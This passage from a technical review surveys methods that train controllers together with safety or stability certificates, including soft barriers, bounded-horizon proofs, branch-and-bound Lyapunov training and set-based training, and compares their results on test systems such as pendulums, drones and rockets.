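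The baseline is again SVG, combined for safety with a constrained Markov decision process. Each step has a cost as well as a reward, and training tries to keep the expected total cost under a limit. This is a softer notion of safety, because if entering the unsafe set costs 1 per run and the limit is 0.01, one run in a hundred may still be unsafe. *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy* (Ma, Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) adds a certificate to constrained learning and learns it together with the controller, but checks it numerically and does not prove it.

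### Results on four systems

The first test system, PJ, has two state variables and a cubic term:

dx₁/dt = α₁x₂,  dx₂/dt = α₂x₁³ + u

The others are an inverted pendulum, a car that must stay in its lane, and a rotating body whose attitude the controller sets through three torques. The pendulum's equations contain a sine, and adding sin φ and cos φ as extra variables makes the system polynomial but raises the number of variables from two to four. The times in the table are averages per training iteration.

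| System | State variables | Property | Semidefinite program | Linear program | SVG baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJ | 2 | safety | found, 0.95 s | found, 0.58 s | no certificate |
| Pendulum | 2 | stability | found, 1.03 s | found, 0.81 s | no certificate |
| Lane keeping | 4 | safety | found, 2.55 s | found, 14.8 s | no certificate |
| Lane keeping | 4 | stability | found, 0.45 s | found, 0.40 s | found |
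| Attitude control | 6 | stability | found, 7.32 s | found, 6.52 s | no certificate |

Most of the certificates were quadratic, including those for the pendulum and attitude control. The lane-keeping barrier needed degree 4 with the semidefinite program and degree 6 with the linear program, which is why the linear program took so long there. SVG's only certificate was a quadratic Lyapunov function for lane keeping. An earlier version of the paper included a system with three state variables, for which SVG produced a Lyapunov function of degree 4 and the joint method produced one of degree 2.

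This comparison is more informative than the one in *Design-while-Verify*, because the authors also searched for a certificate after every SVG update. The baseline had just as many chances to pass, but its training didn't use the failures. On PJ, SVG's controller still entered the unsafe set after 100 iterations, so no barrier could exist for it. The pendulum result is less conclusive, because the search stopped at degree 6 and finding nothing doesn't show that SVG's controller was unstable. The experiments show only that the joint method is better at finding controllers with simple certificates, which its penalty also rewards.

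Running time rises steeply with the number of state variables and the certificate's degree. A sum of squares of degree 6 in six variables needs an 84-by-84 matrix. For attitude control, raising the certificate's degree from 2 to 6 increased the semidefinite program from 475 variables to 26,502, and the linear program from 302 to 4,849. The semidefinite program timed out at degrees 5 and 6, while the linear one finished. On PJ, which has only two state variables, the semidefinite program was faster in this test. Wang and colleagues defend the small benchmarks by noting that finding a certificate is NP-hard even for a given controller, and that comparable work mostly stays below six state variables.

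The controllers are also simple. They are linear for PJ and lane keeping, cubic for attitude control, and include sine and cosine terms for the pendulum. The certificate conditions have to be polynomials, so the method as it stands can't train the neural networks that *Design-while-Verify* handles.

### A proof about the estimated system

The certificate applies to the system with the estimated parameters, which may differ from the real system. For example, the one-state system could be changed to dx/dt = αx + θx, with α estimated as 1 in training when it is really 1.1. A controller with θ = −1.05 would have a valid certificate for the estimated system, but the real state would grow at a rate of 0.05. In the experiments the estimates always converged to the true values, though Wang and colleagues say they can't guarantee this.

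They propose treating the remaining error as a disturbance and searching for a certificate that holds for every parameter value within a bound. In the example, a proof for all α between 0.9 and 1.1 would require θ ≤ −1.1. This approach needs a reliable bound on the error, and the bounds known before training are too wide. For attitude control, α₁ is initially known only to lie between −1 and 2. If α₁ = 0, the first torque has no effect and the angular velocity around that axis never changes, so no controller can bring the body to rest for every value in that range. Estimating α also requires knowing the form of the equations. For environments where that form is unknown, their later work uses soft barriers, which hold only with some probability.

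## What remains of the guarantee in unknown environments and larger systems?

In *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2022) drop the joint method's requirement to know the form of the state equation. They treat the environment as a black box that takes a state and a control input and returns the next state, possibly with some randomness. Noise might occasionally push even a well-controlled system into the unsafe set, so they require only that, from every starting state, the system stay out of it for the whole run with probability at least 1 − η.

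### Training through a learned model

The method trains a model of the environment, a barrier function and the controller together, all as neural networks. The model predicts the next state as

ŝ(t+1) = G(ŝ(t), u(t)) + Σ(ŝ(t)) · W(t)

where G gives the expected next state, W(t) is random noise and Σ sets how strongly the noise acts in each state. Training fits G and Σ to recorded runs by making the observed states as likely as possible.

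Unlike the real environment, this model is differentiable, so a gradient can pass from the barrier through the model to the controller. A real run usually passes through each state only once, but the model can be restarted from any state many times, which is how the method estimates the barrier's average value one step later.

The objective has the same two levels as in the joint method, with a bound on the risk in place of the slack:

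maximize reward − λη\*² − model error

Here η\* is the smallest bound that any barrier can prove for the current controller and model. In each iteration, the algorithm updates the model several times, then moves the controller and the barrier by one gradient step each, without ever solving for η\*.

### How a barrier bounds the chance of failure

A soft barrier B has to satisfy four conditions:

B ≥ 0 everywhere,  B ≥ 1 in the unsafe set,  B ≤ η in the starting set,  E[B(next state)] ≤ B(current state)

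The last one replaces the condition on dB/dt. B may rise in a particular run, but from any state, its average value one step later must not exceed its current value.

Suppose p is the chance that a run enters the unsafe set within the time limit, and that we stop each run when it enters the set or reaches the time limit. B can't rise on average at any step, so its average at the stopping point is at most its starting value, which is at most η. That average is also at least p, because B is at least 1 in the runs that end in the unsafe set and at least 0 in the others, so p ≤ η.

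For example, suppose a system starts at position 1 on a scale from 0 to 10 and moves one step up or down at a time with equal probability. It stays at 0 once it gets there, and 10 is unsafe. The function B(x) = x/10 meets the conditions because its average stays the same when steps up and down are equally likely. It bounds the risk at 10%. If a better controller makes 60% of the steps go down, B(x) = (1.5ˣ − 1)/(1.5¹⁰ − 1) also becomes a valid barrier, and the bound falls to 0.9%. Training adjusts the controller to make such lower barriers possible.

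### Results on systems with up to 13 state variables

The four test systems are a noisy system with two state variables, a pole balanced on a cart, a rocket that has to land, and a drone (UAV) that has to fly around an obstacle. The rocket and the drone each have 13 state variables, which describe position, velocity, orientation and rotation. The two baselines, PPO-L and FOCOPS, are reinforcement-learning methods built on constrained Markov decision processes. Wang and colleagues gave both strict cost limits. The percentages are averages over five training runs, each tested in 500 simulations.

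| System | State variables | Soft barrier, safe runs | Estimated lower bound | PPO-L, safe runs | FOCOPS, safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy 2D system | 2 | 99.9% | 97.6% | 98.9% | 98.7% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 100% | 86.6% | 89.3% | 84.2% |
| Rocket | 13 | 100% | 89.9% | 96.4% | 100% |
| UAV | 13 | 100% | 93.2% | 100% | 91.0% |

Only the soft barrier method did well on all four systems, but on each of the two largest, one baseline also reached 100%. The safer controller didn't always have a lower reward. Its reward was the highest of the three on the rocket, while FOCOPS had a higher one on the cart-pole and the UAV. Neither baseline learns a model of the environment, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the barrier from that of the model.

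Thirteen state variables is more than twice as many as in the largest system in the joint method's experiments, which had six. But the starting sets are small. The rocket and the drone start within a ball of radius 0.1, always at rest and with the same orientation. Training took about 8 hours for the cart-pole and a day for each of the larger systems. The method also requires smooth dynamics, which excludes robots that walk or grasp, since their motion changes abruptly on contact.

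### From a proof to an estimate

Wang and colleagues state that the method gives no deterministic guarantee. The probabilistic guarantee also has gaps, because training checks the barrier conditions only on samples, and only on average. If B is 0 for half of the sampled starting states and 0.1 for the other half, its average is 0.05, but the bound for the second half is still 10%. The training loss also adds up the rises and falls of B, so a fall in one place can cancel out a rise in another. Wang and colleagues criticize constrained Markov decision processes for similarly letting low costs at some times make up for a violation at another.

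The theorem about the real environment avoids these problems by assuming that the barrier formally meets all its conditions. It holds only in the limit of infinitely many recorded runs, when the model's error goes to zero, and it assumes that these runs cover the state space evenly. Runs under a good controller are unlikely to do so, because the controller keeps the system on a narrow path from a small starting set and away from the unsafe region.

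For finite data, the paper gives a practical estimate, which it uses for the lower bounds in the table. It measures the largest distance between real and simulated states, widens the unsafe set by that distance, trains a new barrier, and subtracts that barrier's highest value along simulated runs from 1. Each step again uses samples. In the tests, the barrier sometimes rose along a run, which the paper attributes to model errors and to cases that training hadn't covered.

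The simulations are better evidence about the finished controllers than these bounds. If a controller completes 500 independent runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate from a random starting state is below 0.6%. The barrier's estimate for the cart-pole allows a failure rate of up to 13.4%, so by that figure alone the controller could be worse than PPO-L's, which failed in 10.7% of runs. A barrier could in principle cover every starting state, which random tests can't, but only if its conditions held everywhere. In practice, the barrier is useful here as a training signal.

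*Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) lists soft barriers among the methods that give no practical formal guarantee for neural-network controllers. The paper's own method formally proves safety, but only over a finite time horizon.

### Proofs over a limited number of steps

Wu and colleagues also represent the system by a neural network, but they treat this network as exact and prove safety for it. Training starts with safety one step ahead and extends the horizon step by step. At each stage, α,β-CROWN checks which parts of the starting set are provably safe, and the loss penalizes any computed reachable set that overlaps the unsafe set. The method also records regions that came close to failing earlier, because a controller that learns to be safe at step 20 may otherwise become unsafe at step 10. If parts of the starting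 set remain unproved at the end, additional controllers take over there, each fine-tuned for its own part.

For a drone moving in a plane, with six state variables and fixed obstacles, this gave a proof over 50 steps with four controllers. The best of five baselines gave a proof over 14. For a drone in three dimensions, with 12 state variables, the proof covers 15 steps, compared with 4 for the best baseline. A full run has 500 steps, so the proof for this larger system covers only the first 3%. Tests from 10 million sampled starting states found no violation in the rest of the run.

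These step counts make the baselines look worse than they are, because the count stops at the first step the verifier can't prove for the whole starting set. In a lane-following task, the new method reached 80 steps and the baselines at most 8, but for one baseline the verifier could prove all 80 steps on 99.8% of the starting set. The new method covered the remaining 0.2%, but the reward fell to 214, from 383 for this baseline.

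As with the joint method's estimated parameters, the proof covers only the network that stands in for the system, and not the real system.

### Certified training for stability

In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) return to systems with known equations and to proofs that hold for unlimited time. They train a neural controller together with a Lyapunov function V that has to shrink by a fixed fraction at every step. Meeting this condition guarantees that the system converges to its target, whereas meeting the joint method's conditions does not.

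The condition must hold over a large region, but bounds computed for a large region are very loose. The method therefore divides the region into boxes and computes an upper bound for each box on how badly any state in it violates the condition. These bounds are differentiable, so training can lower them directly. After each pass, the method splits only the boxes that still fail.

The largest system has eight state variables, four for a drone and four for the errors in estimating its state from sensor readings. The number of boxes grew from 44,032 to about 20 million. At the end of training, 94% of them passed, and α,β-CROWN proved the rest by splitting them further. That final check took 0.8 hours starting from the boxes made in training, but timed out after 12 hours when started from scratch.

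An earlier method, which trains on individual counterexamples, needed 8.9 hours of verification for the same task and proved stability for a region 164 times smaller. The new method's verification is faster partly because it moves work into training, which took 2 hours instead of 7.5 minutes. For the six-variable drone, the new method took slightly longer in total (1.51 hours versus 1.24) but certified a region 16 times larger.

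Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they treat only low-dimensional systems. Their controllers have only eight neurons in each hidden layer. In their eight-variable system, the certified region fills only about 0.1% of the box they search, although any rounded region fills little of a box in eight dimensions. Formal checks remain difficult for others too. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, a 2025 paper on the same problem, confirms some of its results only by searching for counterexamples or simulating trajectories.

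### Training with sets to make verification easier

In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) use larger controllers, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. They assume the controller reads a slightly wrong state. At each training step, they pass the whole set of possible readings through the network and penalize the size of the resulting set of control inputs. The controller learns to react in much the same way to similar readings, which also keeps a verifier's over-approximation small.

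On a navigation task, the verifier CORA took 423 seconds to verify a controller with ordinary training and 2 seconds to verify one trained with sets. Two other verifiers could handle only the set-trained controller. Across the benchmarks, set-trained controllers could be verified for disturbances up to nine times larger than controllers with ordinary training could. But the most robust controllers can be overcautious. One, for a drone that moves only up and down, reaches its goal more slowly.

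The method of Wendl and colleagues is closer to the distillation method of Fan and colleagues than to *Design-while-Verify*. Training makes the network easier to verify, but it doesn't compute where the closed-loop system can go, so a separate verification is still needed afterwards. No verifier can yet handle the more complex simulated robots common in reinforcement learning, and for these Wendl and colleagues report only tests against simulated attacks.

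### Larger systems with differentiable reachable sets

Chaudhury and colleagues, whose method uses differentiable reachable sets, also tested a drone with six state variables and a network with hidden layers of 24, 48 and 24 neurons. The starting set was one unit wide in every variable, compared with 0.02 for the neural networks in *Design-while-Verify*, and the computed sets avoided both obstacles over 20 steps. In a test with the unicycle, the set at step 23 lay inside the set at step 22. The system can never leave such a set once inside, so a calculation over a limited time yields a guarantee for unlimited time. This guarantee was loose because the set was about 5.5 units wide and the goal only 1.

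Some of this progress comes from working in discrete time. The proofs by Chaudhury, Wu, Shi and their colleagues cover the states at each time step but not the motion in between, so a fast vehicle could in principle cross a thin obstacle between two steps. *Design-while-Verify* uses Flow* to enclose the motion between steps as well.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* covers continuous time as well. It restricts the polynomials in its Taylor models to a simple form whose size grows only quadratically with the number of state variables, which lets a graphics processor handle many sets at once. The experiments include real hardware and go up to 72 dimensions. The sets are sound for the model and the assumed disturbances, but training only penalizes their size, and a small set can still overlap an obstacle.

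### Simpler controllers and local repairs

Some groups make proofs easier by restricting the controller. In *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis* (2023), Yuning Wang and He Zhu train controllers that are short programs. They use a verifier to measure the worst safety violation and then reduce it. Trainify (2022) divides the state space into cells and gives the network the same input throughout each cell, so the verifier handles one control input per cell instead of enclosing the network's outputs. If the check fails, Trainify makes the cells finer and continues training. CAROL, by Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, leaves the controller unrestricted. It learns a model of the environment, as the soft barrier method does, and passes sets of states through it to bound the effect of disturbances on the reward.

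Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, use cells for a different purpose. They argue that retraining after a failed check changes the controller everywhere and may cause new failures, so they change its behaviour only in selected cells. When the reachable set overlaps the unsafe set, their procedure looks for another control input that avoids the overlap. If there is none, for example because a car is already going too fast to brake, the procedure goes back one step and tries again. The repair is sound and always terminates, and it worked on three benchmarks. It is an alternative to putting the verifier inside training, at least for controllers made of cells, since an ordinary neural network has no separate parts that can be changed without affecting the rest.

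### How other groups use Huang's papers

Of the groups that train with sets or bounds, only Chaudhury and colleagues ran one of Huang's training methods. They say their work builds on *Design-while-Verify* and the joint method. Shi and colleagues cite soft barriers, POLAR and *POLAR-Express* as related work, and Wu and colleagues cite soft barriers, but both groups compare their results with other methods. Wendl and colleagues cite Huang only as a co-author of a report on a verification competition. The newer methods handle larger networks and starting sets than Huang's methods do, but most have not been compared directly with them on the same task. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) describes the use of reachability analysis in training as "still relatively underexplored".

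### Huang's work since 2024

Huang's more recent papers are mainly about delays, where a controller has to act on old information. He co-authored *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Strongly Delayed Feedback Through Auxiliary Short Delays* (2024), which uses an easier task with a short delay to help learn one with a long delay, and *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* (2025), which predicts the current state from outdated observations. Both cite the joint method and soft barriers, but they study learning under delay rather than formal proof.

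Delays matter for safety. The proofs in *Design-while-Verify* assume that the controller always reads the current state, but a delay of two sampling periods could use up all the time the paper's car has to react.

The closest successor to the soft barrier paper is "State-wise safe reinforcement learning with pixel observations" (2024). *Inverse Delayed Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists Huang as a co-author of that paper. Its method learns a barrier-like function from camera images, which takes it further from formal proof than the soft barrier paper. Huang still names the formal verification and design of learning algorithms as his main interest, and he led a project on safe autonomous driving under uncertainty that was due to run from July 2024 to July 2026.
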